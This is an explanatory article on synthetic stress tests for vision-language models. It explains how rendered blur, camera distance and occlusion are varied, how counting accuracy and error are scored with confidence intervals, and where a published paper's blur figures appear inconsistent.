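# Synthetic stress tests for vision-language models: rendered blur, distance and occlusion, and what they predict about real use

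## What a synthetic stress test is and what it is meant to show

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can be given a photograph of a shelf and asked how many boxes are on it. A synthetic stress test measures how much a VLM's answers worsen under bad viewing conditions. It uses rendered scenes, which are images that a computer generates from a 3D model of objects, lights and a camera. The tester increases one factor, such as lens blur, camera distance or how much objects cover one another, and keeps the rest of the scene the same. If the answers get worse, that change is the likely cause.

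The method combines two older lines of work. *CLEVR* (2016) introduced rendered pictures of simple solids, with questions that a program generated from the known contents of each scene. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of computed noise, blur and weather effects for testing image classifiers. Tests of VLMs later used both ideas. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) used rendered chess and poker scenes with adjustable blur, camera distance and overlap, and *SynDORBench* (2026) contains more than 54,000 questions about people in scenes with controlled distance and light.

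### How a vision-language model processes a picture

Before a vision-language model processes a picture, software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit. Newer models have higher limits. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models before version 4.7 receive a frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels at 1456 × 819, and later ones receive it at full size. OpenAI documents a similar change. For GPT-4.1, one of the models that Arnould and colleagues tested, the high-detail setting reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels, which shrinks the same frame to 1365 × 768. GPT-6 Astra keeps the full size by default. A steel washer 30 pixels wide in the original is about 21 pixels wide when GPT-4.1 processes it.

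The picture is then divided into small squares, or patches, of 28 × 28 pixels for Claude and 32 × 32 for GPT-6 Astra. The shrunken washer is smaller than a patch of either size. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents how the patch looks in its surroundings. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), one widely used family of open models from Alibaba then uses a small second network, the merger, to compress every block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into a single visual token, in the format that the language model uses for words. The patches here are 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 896 × 896 pixels produces 56 × 56 = 3,136 vectors. The merger divides that number by four, which gives 784 tokens, as in the formula in *VTCBench* (2025).

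The language model receives the visual tokens and the question in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context just as word vectors do. The model then generates its answer as an ordinary text model does, one token at a time, each based on the picture, the question and the answer so far.

No step in this chain requires the model to count the washers one by one, so its total may be wrong. Anthropic warns customers that Claude's counts are approximate, especially with large numbers of small objects. OpenAI gives the same warning about counting and adds that its models have trouble with exact positions, such as those on a chessboard.

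Distance, blur and overlap can each cause errors in a different way. A distant object covers fewer image patches. Blur removes the edges that separate objects, and when two objects overlap, the encoder may have evidence of only one. Readers can't detect these problems from the answer alone, because wrong counts read as fluently as correct ones.

### Why a high average can hide a failure

Arnould and colleagues say that concrete tasks, such as counting items on a conveyor belt, should decide which model to choose. Suppose a factory films metal brackets on a belt and wants a VLM to count them in every frame. Before buying, it tests the model on 1,000 frames. In 900 of them the brackets lie apart and in focus, and the model counts 97% of these frames correctly. In the other 100 the picture is blurred or the brackets lie in a heap, and the model gets half of them right. The overall score is 92%,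 which looks good enough. Then somebody knocks the camera out of focus, so every frame is blurred and accuracy falls to 50%. The factory could not have predicted this drop from the overall score alone.

The figures in that example are invented, but *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found the same pattern in a real model. It took the multiple-choice questions of MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and altered the pictures in 133 ways. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 90.2% on the clean pictures. Of the 42 alterations in their mildest form, 31 lowered its score by one percentage point or less, and its average loss over all 133 settings works out at about 2.5 points. The worst setting lowered its score by 30.2 points, which a buyer who knew only the clean score and the average loss would have no reason to expect.

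A model that scores higher on clean pictures is not necessarily more robust. In the same experiment, InternVL3.5-8B scored 89.1% on clean pictures and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4%, but InternVL lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 11 of the 133 settings, while Qwen did so in only five. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, with 14 corruptions across seven test sets, in which accuracy and robustness were also only weakly correlated.

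Some benchmarks can barely measure the effect of even severe image damage, because models can answer many of the questions without looking at the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images. Qwen3-VL-4B still scored about 24% on MMMU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, compared with 31.5% with the images. Only about seven points depend on vision, so blur can lower the score by roughly that much at most.

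Breaking the score down by condition helps, but accuracy can still mislead. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that 13 VLMs gave to every option, not just the answer they chose. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making those probabilities less trustworthy, because some wrong answers became right through unstable changes.

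### Three ways to make the picture harder

To learn how the bracket counter behaves under blur, a tester needs blurred pictures, and there are three ways to get them.

The tester can build the belt in a 3D program and render it repeatedly, changing only one setting and holding the rest fixed. This is called a controlled perturbation. The brackets stay exactly where they were, and the correct count, the ground truth, comes from the file that describes the scene, so nobody has to count by hand. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this using synthetic data as a probe. They point out that it also covers situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and that researchers have explored it much less than training on synthetic data. The drawback is that rendered images lack the untidiness of real pictures. *VQA and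 Visual Reasoning* (2022), an overview of the field, notes this drawback in CLEVR, whose computer-generated images do not always reflect the lighting, the variety of objects and the ambiguity of real ones.

Working from a real photograph avoids some of that loss. The tester takes an existing picture of the belt and applies a formula to its pixels, a method called image corruption. The oil stains and reflections are real, and the original photograph is the comparison. But the formula has only a flat picture to work on. An ordinary blur filter softens near and far objects alike, whereas a lens keeps one distance sharp and blurs the others. A filter also cannot move the camera back or place one bracket behind another. To test occlusion, Saxena and colleagues laid masks over the picture in the centre, at random or in a grid. The masks hide things without putting any object in front of them.

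The strength of a corruption is also hard to interpret. Designers set levels such as "low" and "high" by how the picture looks, not in a physical unit such as metres of distance. A picture that looks only slightly damaged to a person can be harder for a model than one that looks badly damaged. In the Saxena experiment, a severe change of brightness lowered nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1.

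Alternatively, the tester can collect real photographs taken under hard conditions, but these usually have no clean version for comparison. The main experiment in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a degraded picture with its clean original inside the model. It could not be run on the study's 543 photographs from ExDark, a collection of real low-light pictures, because they have no well-lit originals.

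Photographers can also vary one setting while keeping the scene the same, but it takes work. *The RealDefocus Benchmark for Defocus Deblurring* (2026) describes RealDefocus, a dataset of 23,000 pairs of real photographs from 4,400 scenes. Each pair shows one scene at two apertures, with the sharp f/22 picture as the reference. The dataset is meant for training and testing software that removes blur, but a photographic stress test would also require photographing thousands of scenes to vary one setting.

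### A rendered picture is itself a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Hofmeijer and colleagues list changes in weather, image quality and operating environment among the causes. For the bracket counter, a scratched lens cover or a new supplier with darker brackets would cause a shift. Shifts like these, which arise in the world rather than in software, are called natural shifts.

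Using rendered images to study one shift, such as blur, introduces a second shift, because the images are not photographs. Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss the familiar form of this problem, the synthetic-to-real gap, in which a model trained on rendered images does worse on real ones. In a stress test the shift runs the other way, since most VLMs are trained largely on images from the web and are given rendered ones only in the test.

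The effect of using rendered images instead of photographs seems to vary. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked models which objects two pictures share, using both photographs and scenes from a video-game engine. The rendered scenes were generally harder. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the scenes differ from the training data, but the renders also had odder backgrounds and proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control, so the result does not isolate the effect of rendering. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) found that models did slightly but consistently worse on photorealistic synthetic street scenes than on photographs, though their ranking stayed the same. In *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how a car is moving from its camera footage, a representative VLM scored about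 the same on real and simulated drives.

A stress test mostly measures how much a model's score drops as pictures get harder, so it would do little harm if the model scored lower on renders than on photographs by a constant amount. Say a model counts correctly in 90% of sharp photographs and 70% of blurred ones. If it scores 85% and 65% on the matching renders, both scores are too low, but the test still correctly measures the 20-point loss from blur. If it scores 85% and 45%, the measured loss is 40 points, twice the real one. The test therefore depends on the gap between renders and photographs staying the same as the pictures get harder, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic images tend to vary less than real ones in their fine detail, probably because their textures are simpler. Blur removes fine detail, so it may affect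 renders and photographs differently. Whether blurred renders are easier or harder than blurred photographs has to be tested.

### The claim under examination

Arnould and colleagues tested eight models that were current in mid-2025. They write that their additional results confirm that synthetic stress tests are necessary "in assessing the real-world readiness of multimodal models". This statement contains three claims: that the tests reveal failures, that the failures also occur in real images, and that the scores predict performance in use. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and a person can accept the first two and still reject the third.

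Rendered pictures alone are enough to show that a test reveals failures, provided that the score falls as one setting gets harder and that the setting causes the fall. Other factors can also affect the score noticeably. When Arnould and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy at counting poker cards changed by up to 5%.

Photographs are needed to show that the same failures occur in real images. The most direct evidence comes from paired scenes, in which the same arrangement of objects is both rendered and photographed. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work on object detectors in which simulation reproduced many of the trends from real-world tests, and they add that any such conclusion depends on how faithful and representative the simulation is. Arnould and colleagues list more realistic images, closer to industrial scenes, as an improvement still to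 make.

Prediction requires the most information, because you also need to know the mix of distances, lighting, blur and clutter that the system will meet in use. The bracket counter was right in 97% of good frames and 50% of bad ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 92% if one frame in ten is bad, and 78% if four in ten are. If all goes well, a stress test supplies the accuracy for good and bad frames, but the share of bad frames has to come from the factory.

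## How a rendered test is built and scored

A rendered test begins as a short text file. In BYO-Eval, the toolkit behind the chess and poker scenes of Arnould and colleagues, this file lists what varies and what stays fixed. To test how well a model counts chess pieces in blurred pictures, for example, the tester enters piece counts from 1 to 4 and five levels of blur, asks for five images of each combination, and sets fixed values for the camera, lights and table. Anything the tester leaves out takes a default value. The file also contains a random seed, a number that lets anyone generate the same random arrangements again.

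### From the settings file to a score

A script expands the file into one full description per image and passes each description to Blender, a free 3D program that other software can control. Blender clears the previous scene, sets up the table, the camera and the lights, and builds the board. The script keeps track of where every square is, so it can place a king on row 0, column 4 automatically. A poker scene needs more instructions because it includes each player's cards and piles of chips, plus the shared cards on the table.

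When Blender saves the picture, the script saves a record of the scene next to it. The record lists the type, position and colour of every piece, the camera settings and the level of blur.

The question comes from a fixed list, which includes "How many pieces are there in the image?" A second script computes the correct answer from the record. For chess it counts the pieces, and for poker it adds up the shared cards, the players' cards and any overlapping cards. The model then receives the picture and the question, and the software searches its reply for a number and compares that number with the correct answer.

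That search can fail when a reply contains several numbers, as in "3 rows of 4, so 12 pieces", where only the last one is the answer. Arnould and colleagues therefore tell a model to put its final answer in curly brackets when they ask it to think step by step. In *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a counting test with seven open models, some free-form replies reached the length limit before the model had given a number, so the researchers published scores only for questions with a list of options. Precautions like these keep a badly formatted reply from being mistaken for a failure of vision.

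### Why the test uses every combination

Arnould and colleagues write the design as a product:

D = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

Each V is the list of values for one variable, and D is the set of all their combinations. Four counts and five blur levels give 4 × 5 = 20 combinations, or cells. With five images in each cell, the test has 100 images. Adding seven camera distances would raise the total to 700, so in practice a tester can include only a few variables at once.

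Varying one thing at a time would take fewer images. The tester could run the four piece counts in sharp pictures, then the five blur levels with a single piece on the board. The two series share a cell, which leaves eight cells and 40 images. But this plan never puts several pieces into a blurred picture, so it can't show whether blur does more harm on a fuller board. The full grid can show this, and Arnould and colleagues used it to find that blur, rather than the number of pieces, caused most of GPT-4.1's difficulty in their blurred chess scenes.

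### Accuracy and the size of the error

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of replies that match the true count exactly. Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far off the replies are:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |predicted count − true count|

Here n is the number of images and Σ sums over them. Normalised MAE divides each error by the true count before averaging, so miscounting by one raises the result more when there are three objects than when there are thirty.

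Suppose a model looks at four boards with 2, 5, 10 and 20 pieces and answers 2, 5, 9 and 23. Its accuracy is 50%. Its errors are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so its MAE is 1. The normalised errors are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.15, which average to about 0.06.

The three scores can rank models differently. Accuracy alone treats a near miss and a wild guess alike, so *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how VLMs count internally, adds a score that accepts answers within one of the truth. A warehouse that needs a rough stock estimate could tolerate many near misses, but a packing line that must put exactly 12 brackets in a box could not. A single absurd reply can dominate MAE, which also doesn't show whether a model counts too many or too few, so the tester has to keep the sign of each error. GPT-4.1 tended to count slightly too many chess pieces and clearly too few poker cards, which MAE alone would not have shown.

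### How well models count when nothing is in the way

Before adding blur or distance, a tester needs to know how well the model does without them. Arnould and colleagues rendered 40 chessboards for each number of pieces. Three of their models, all from 2025, gave the exact count this often:

| Model | 1–4 pieces | 5–9 pieces | 10–21 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87% | 58% | 40% |
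| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, open) | 75% | 61% | 27% |

A stress test can measure less when the model already makes many mistakes without the added stress. GPT-4.1 is wrong almost half the time on a full board, so blur can't lower its accuracy as much, and the effect is harder to tell from ordinary miscounting. That is a good reason to test blur with only one to four pieces, as Arnould and colleagues did.

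These tests are cheap to run. Testing GPT-4.1 once on 210 chess images, ten for each count from 1 to 21, took about 12 minutes and cost $0.44 in OpenAI fees, or roughly a fifth of a cent per image, not including the computer time for rendering.

Asking a model how well it can count would take even less work, but the answer is not very useful. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open models to predict their accuracy on photographs with 1–3 objects, 4–6 objects and so on up to 21–50. Every model underestimated how much its accuracy would drop as the number of objects increased, and 22 predicted about the same accuracy for the most objects as for the fewest. For most models, the average drop among the other models was closer to the actual drop than the model's own prediction was.

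Newer models count much better on the simplest synthetic pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models on pictures of up to 60 dots. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number in 96–100% of them, depending on the test condition, compared with 58–80% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18–48% for GPT-5 mini. Plain dots are now too easy to reveal much about a model like Gemini. On FSC-147, a collection of photographs that each show many similar objects, Gemini was right only about half the time. Those photographs differ from the dots in many ways at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

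In Kim and Moon's photographs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the other models as the number of objects grew. But current models still make large errors when it is less obvious what to count. *PhysCount* (2026) distinguishes between the number of times something appears in a picture and the number of physical objects. A cup and its reflection, for example, are two appearances of one object. GPT-6 Astra was off by 3.0 on average when counting appearances and by 2.7 when counting objects. People were off by less than 0.04 on both.

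### Exact answers and fresh images

One advantage of rendering is that the tester has an exact correct answer, because the scene record shows how many objects the script placed. But if one object completely hides another, nobody could give that answer from the picture, so the tester must also check which objects are visible.

The second advantage is that the images are new. A model can't have memorised a chessboard rendered after its training ended, but its training data may well include the questions and answers of a published photo benchmark.

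Fresh images do not rule out every kind of leak, though, because a model can learn a generator's style. In *Advancing Multimodal LLMs by Large-Scale 3D Visual Instruction Dataset Generation*, He, Zeng and colleagues trained older open models on synthetic pictures of objects seen from known directions, together with some photographs of people, then asked them which way an object was facing. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 11% to 86% on new synthetic pictures, made from 3D models that were not in the training set, and from 23% to 59% on photographs. Some of what it learned about direction carried over to photographs, but its synthetic score rose twice as much. BYO-Eval's code is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of its chessboards. The model's score on new ones would then be a weaker measure of its general visual ability.

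### From control to cause

Arnould and colleagues hold the other settings constant, so they attribute any change in the score to the one they vary. The logic is sound, but one setting can change several things in the picture. For example, a board with 20 pieces has more objects than a board with five, more of its surface covered, and less space between the pieces. Any of these differences may affect a model's score.

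Fu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of objects from the effects of total area and crowding. They scattered 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures over a white background. In the baseline, every object was the same size, so more objects covered more area. In a second condition, the total area stayed fixed and the objects shrank as their number grew. In a third, the objects had to fit inside an outline of roughly constant length, which crowded them together. The four stronger models scored 78%, 79% and 78% in the three conditions, which suggests that neither total area nor crowding affected them much. The three weaker models improved from 20% to 32% when the total area was fixed.

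Even with this careful design, the weaker models may have improved simply because the objects were bigger and easier to see. According to the published measurements, objects in the fixed-area condition were larger than in the baseline at every count below 100.

Another part of the experiment isolates its factor better. Fu and colleagues kept every object's size and position the same but replaced the textured pictures with flat, single-coloured silhouettes. The stronger models' score dropped from 78% to 72%, then returned to 78% when plain dots replaced the silhouettes. Position and size can't explain either change. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) also keeps locations fixed. It starts from black circles on white and changes only their shape, colour or texture, or the background.

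A cause found this way is also established only for the scene in which the tester found it. Blur might reduce accuracy more on a dark table than on a light one, and a test with only one table would not reveal the difference.

### How much five images can show

Before looking for the cause of a drop in score, a tester has to be sure that the drop is real. Arnould and colleagues used between 5 and 40 images per level, depending on the experiment. A model that gets four out of five images right at one level has an accuracy of 80%, but with so few images, luck plays a large part in that result.

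A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, Wilson's formula is a common choice, and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), a study of how VLMs judge depth, uses it for that reason. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of images and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model gets four out of five images right, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 38% to 96%, so the model could be usually wrong or nearly perfect. The same 80% score gives an interval of 65% to 90% with 40 images and 76% to 84% with 400.

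The more cells a grid has, the more likely it is that at least one will score badly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all 20 cells of the example grid, we should still expect about one cell in which it got two or fewer of the five images right. Anyone looking for weak spots would then find one that did not exist. Looking at whole rows is safer. Each blur level has 20 images, and 16 right out of 20 gives an interval of 58% to 92%, which is still wide but narrow enough to detect a large drop in accuracy.

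Perfect scores need the same caution. In the 210-image run, according to the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with up to three pieces. But a score of ten out of ten at one level is compatible with a true accuracy of only 72%. *RealityBench* (2026), which uses simulated frames to test how well models document physical work, gives an interval with every score, but the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score on one question runs from 100% to 100%. No finite set of pictures can justify that much certainty. The benchmark's intervals are more informative where models make mistakes. Opus 5.5 read a gap on a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch in 36% of frames (interval 24% to 48%), and the earlier Opus 5 did so in 15% (7% to 24%). The newer model is very probably better at this, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

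A tester can measure a drop in accuracy more precisely, with the same number of images, by reusing the same arrangements in each condition. Suppose a model counts 30 of 40 sharp boards correctly and 24 of 40 blurred ones, a drop of 15 points. If the blurred boards show new arrangements, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −5 to 35 points, so there may be no drop at all. If the same 40 arrangements appear in both sets, and seven boards go from right to wrong while one goes from wrong to right, the interval narrows to about 2 to 28 points, because differences between easy and hard arrangements cancel out. Kim and Moon do this in their tests of blur and other image damage, using the same 100 questions per task at every level. Asking about each picture in several wordings doesn't have this benefit, because six wordings and five pictures produce 30 replies but still cover only five scenes.

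### How the wording changes the score

Arnould and colleagues also varied the text around the question. They gave the model no preamble ("neutral"), general hints about the scene ("helpful"), or an instruction to think step by step. They combined each of these with two answer formats. In the declarative format, the model completes a sentence such as "The number of pieces in the image is:". In the missing-word format, it fills a gap, as in "There are ____ pieces in the image."

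The counting baseline above uses the helpful preamble with the declarative format, the combination that usually worked best, so a customer who types a bare question may get worse results. The step-by-step preamble helped in some cases but often made answers about blurred pictures worse, perhaps because an early misreading carried over into the later steps. That finding applies to models from 2025. Many current models reason before they answer unless the user turns this off, and Kim and Moon turned it off, or down to the lowest level, for the main results above.

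If the tester uses the same text at every blur level, the text can't by itself explain why the score falls from one level to the next. But the effect of blur can depend on the wording. In the blurred chess scenes, Llama 4 Scout did surprisingly well with the best combination and collapsed with the missing-word format, whereas the two GPT models held up under most combinations. A tester who tried only the missing-word format would conclude that Scout can't count in blurred pictures, while one who tried only the declarative format would judge it much more favorably. Testers can address this by making wording another variable in the grid, though that takes more queries.

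### What a model expects to see

Chess and poker have familiar rules and layouts, so a model may answer from its training instead of from the picture. Arnould and colleagues showed Llama 4 Scout a 4 × 4 board with a single piece and asked for the piece's position, counting from 0. They had told it in the preamble that this was not a real chess game. Scout still often answered 7, which is the last row or column of a normal 8 × 8 board and does not exist on a 4 × 4 one.

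An error like that has little to do with visual perception, so a better lens or a closer camera would not fix it. A chess test may therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do with objects it has no expectations about, such as the metal brackets on a belt. The poker scenes confirm that the choice of game matters. GPT-4.1 counted the cards correctly only about half the time with up to nine on the table, and with more than nine it missed two or three on average. Arnould and colleagues suspect that the less regular layout is the cause.

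Researchers can detect such expectations by building pictures that contradict them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs each original image with an altered version and measures how often a model gives the answer that fits the usual object instead of the one shown. Showing both versions side by side often helped with counts and layouts, but models still missed some changes. *Spatial457* (2025) instead balances its objects' properties. If every option is correct equally often and a model still prefers one, the preference must come from the model.

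### Newer scene generators

*BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (2024), an adjustable generator that preceded BYO-Eval, let researchers change the lighting, the camera, and the position and state of objects in simulated scenes. Since then, developers have mostly worked on making the scenes richer without losing control over them.

*InfiniBench* (Wang, Xue and Gao, 2025) lets the tester describe a room in ordinary language. A language model translates the description into rules, such as three monitors on a desk, and a separate program searches for a layout that satisfies them. The tester can control the number of objects, their arrangement and the viewpoint separately, for instance by adding irrelevant objects while keeping the relevant ones the same. The program also checks that each object in the question is fully in view and that nothing blocks it. In crowded rooms, its scenes scored 0.98 out of 1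 for matching the description, against 0.64 for those of Infinigen, an earlier generator.

This convenience can weaken the tester's control over the scene. If three monitors do not fit on the desk, the language model revises the rules to specify a larger desk. A tester who wanted to change only the number of monitors has then also changed the size of the desk, and has to compare the final scenes to notice.

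To make more realistic images, He and colleagues render an object from a known direction and distance, extract its outlines and depth, and have an image generator produce a lifelike picture from them. Each object appears in 8 orientations, from 3 viewpoints and at 3 distances, which makes 72 combinations. But the image generator can depart from the outlines, so the recorded answer may no longer match the picture. For their benchmark, He and colleagues had people check all 1,200 synthetic images and the 3,600 questions about them, although rendering was supposed to make such manual work unnecessary.

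## Depth-of-field blur

A lens focuses at only one distance, and objects nearer or farther away look softer. The depth of field is the range of distances within which objects still look sharp. On the bracket belt, the top of a tall heap can fall outside that range, and a knock to the camera can shift the range off the belt altogether.

### How large the blur is

Light from a single point on an object reaches the whole width of the lens, which bends it into a cone that narrows to a tip behind the glass. If the sensor sits exactly at the tip, the point appears as a point. If the sensor sits in front of the tip or behind it, it cuts across the cone, and the point appears as a small disc. The thin-lens model, which treats the lens as flat and flawless, gives the diameter of this disc:

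c = f² · |s − s₀| / (N · s · (s₀ − f))

Here c is the diameter of the disc on the sensor, f is the focal length of the lens, s is the distance to the object, and s₀ is the distance at which the lens is focused. N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the aperture, the opening that lets light in. All lengths are in the same unit.

The formula follows from the geometry of the cone. A thin lens focuses light from distance s to a point at distance v behind it, where 1/s + 1/v = 1/f. The sensor is at v₀, where light from the focus distance s₀ converges. The cone is f/N wide at the lens and narrows to a point at v, so its width at the sensor is (f/N) · |v − v₀| / v. Solving the lens equation for v and v₀ and substituting gives the formula above. *Zero-Shot Depth from Defocus* (Zuo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to make training images for a network that estimates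 distance from blur.

Take a 50 mm lens in front of a sensor 36 mm wide, focused at 2 m. These values are assumptions, because Arnould and colleagues do not state which lens their virtual camera has. Their default picture is 1,920 pixels wide, and their default board is 70 cm long. If the camera looks along the board and focuses on its centre, a chess piece at the far edge stands at 2.35 m, and

c = 50² × 350 / (N × 2,350 × 1,950) ≈ 0.191/N mm.

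One pixel covers 36/1,920 = 0.01875 mm of the sensor, so the disc is about 10.2/N pixels across. BYO-Eval has five named blur settings, each with its own f-number. The last column of the table accounts for how GPT-4.1 resizes a 1920 × 1080 picture at its high-detail setting.

| Setting | F-number | Disc in the rendered picture | Disc after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | f/9 | 1.1 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
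| Low | f/4 | 2.5 pixels | 1.8 pixels |
| Medium | f/2 | 5.1 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
| High | f/1 | 10.2 pixels | 7.2 pixels |
| Very high | f/0.5 | 20.4 pixels | 14.5 pixels |

At f/9 the blur disc is barely larger than a pixel, so the piece is practically sharp. At f/0.5 the disc is about a fifth as wide as a board square. That is enough to erase small details, such as the cross on a king, but it would rarely blur together two pieces on neighbouring squares.

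Blur depends on the piece's distance and the camera angle as well as the f-number. A piece at the near edge of the same board, 1.65 m from the camera, gets a disc of 14.5/N pixels, almost 50% larger than the disc at the far edge. From 60° above the table, the angle in the toolkit's example file, the far edge lies only 17.5 cm behind the focus, and its disc shrinks to about 5.5/N pixels. From directly overhead, the whole board lies at one distance and stays nearly sharp at any f-number. Changing the camera angle therefore changes the blur even when the blur setting stays the same, so testers should record the disc's size in pixels.

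An aperture of f/0.5 is far outside the range of ordinary lenses. The widest setting in the photographs by Zuo and colleagues is f/1.4. *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds depth-of-field blur to composed training pictures, with f-numbers drawn from 1.4 to 16. But blur as strong as the blur at f/0.5 is fairly common. The example lens, opened only to f/2 and focused at 2 m, produces the same 20-pixel disc for an object 4.9 m away. A badly focused camera could easily blur a whole belt that much.

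### What blur did to counting

Arnould and colleagues tested five models on blurred chessboards with one to four pieces. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.3% at low blur to 55% at high blur, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 63.9% to 25%.

| Model | Accuracy, low blur | Accuracy, medium blur | Accuracy, high blur | MAE, medium blur | MAE, high blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% | 74% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
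| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6% | 76% | 51% | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.9% | 59% | 25% | 0.54 | 8.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 5.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 39% | 26% | 1.59 | 4.58 |

Most of the drop in performance came between medium and high blur, which fits the disc sizes in the worked example. If the low, medium and high levels correspond to f/9, f/2 and f/0.5, the disc grows by about four pixels from low to medium and by about fifteen from medium to high. A tester who stopped at medium blur would have judged all five models fairly robust.

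The mean absolute errors show that the models sometimes counted too many pieces. No board had more than four pieces, so a model that only overlooked pieces could be off by at most four. Scout's mean error at high blur was 8.23, so it must sometimes have reported far more pieces than there were. The same reasoning applies to Maverick and Gemma. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how large the errors are. Maverick was right on 40% of the boards at both medium and high blur, but its mean error rose from 0.69 to 5.74.

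Arnould and colleagues suggest that blur merges pixels and so creates the illusion of extra objects. This is a guess, and merging could just as well lower the count by making two pieces look like one. The models may instead default to what is typical of a chessboard, as Scout did when it placed a piece on row 7 of a four-row board. A full chess set has 32 pieces, so if Scout answered 32 for a little over a quarter of the blurred boards and came close on the rest, its mean error would be about 8. The individual replies would show whether this happened.

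The conclusion that blur, rather than the number of pieces, caused most of GPT-4.1's difficulty also needs some care, because it rests on normalised MAE. That measure stayed roughly level, or even fell, as the number of pieces grew, but the absolute error can still be larger on fuller boards. A normalised error of 0.25 means an average miscount of a quarter of a piece on a board with one piece, and of a whole piece on a board with four.

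The two GPT models again did best on 50 blurred poker scenes, though somewhat worse than on chess. Maverick did better with the cards than with the chess pieces, so a model's resistance to blur depends partly on the objects in the image.

### Inconsistencies in the published figures

For four of the five models, the low-blur accuracy is the same, to a tenth of a point, as the score in the paper's general counting table, which covers boards with 1 to 21 pieces and no added blur. Two different tests are unlikely to agree that closely for four models, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

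If the copy is in the blur table, the real low-blur scores are missing. GPT-4.1 correctly counted the pieces on 94% of the sharp boards with one to four pieces, so high blur may have lowered its score by about 39 points instead of 19. But the mistake could also be in the general table, in which case the low-blur figures could be correct. In that table, GPT-4.1-mini scores 80.6% on boards with 1 to 21 pieces, whereas its results by number of pieces (87%, 58% and 40%) average only 53% when each number of pieces is weighted equally.

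Comparing medium with high blur avoids the doubtful row. Between those levels, GPT-4.1 lost 19 points, GPT-4.1-mini 25, Scout 34, Gemma 13 and Maverick none. The chess blur set has 191 images, or about 38 per level if the levels are equally large. With that few images, GPT-4.1's 55% has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 70%, so the size of each loss is uncertain. Scout's loss is too large to be chance, and strong blur almost certainly made at least some of these models count much worse.

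The blur levels are also numbered inconsistently. Level 5 is the strongest blur in the table of results but the weakest in the plots for GPT-4.1 and Scout, so anyone who combined the two would wrongly conclude that blur helps. The commentary on those plots also describes Scout's error as only marginally higher than GPT-4.1's, while in the table it is twelve times as high. The plots come from a separate set of runs with five images per level, so a few extreme errors in only one set could explain the difference.

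Arnould and colleagues describe the blur in two ways. In the toolkit's settings, it comes from opening the virtual aperture, which blurs objects according to their distance. In the discussion of the results, they describe a localised blur, typically at the centre of the picture, that also imitates motion. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a camera that focuses on the middle of the board leaves the centre sharpest. The paper attributes some errors near the centre to blur there, but it is unclear whether the centre was blurred.

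### Damage computed on existing pictures

A blur filter needs no 3D scene, so testers can apply it to existing pictures and ask about much more than chess pieces. VLM-RobustBench, a benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, contains 49 alterations. Forty-two come in three strengths: five kinds of blur, four of noise, five of weather, two of digital damage such as JPEG compression, five geometric distortions, three masks, ten changes of colour or tone, five changes of resolution, and three additions such as a watermark. The other seven, which include mirroring and greyscale, are either on or off, so there are 133 settings in total.

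The researchers applied every setting to the pictures of 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, which had to answer with only an option's letter. For each question, every model received the same damaged picture, with identical random noise.

Saxena and colleagues call the number of points that a model loses without any pictures its visual gain:

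VG = accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy without pictures

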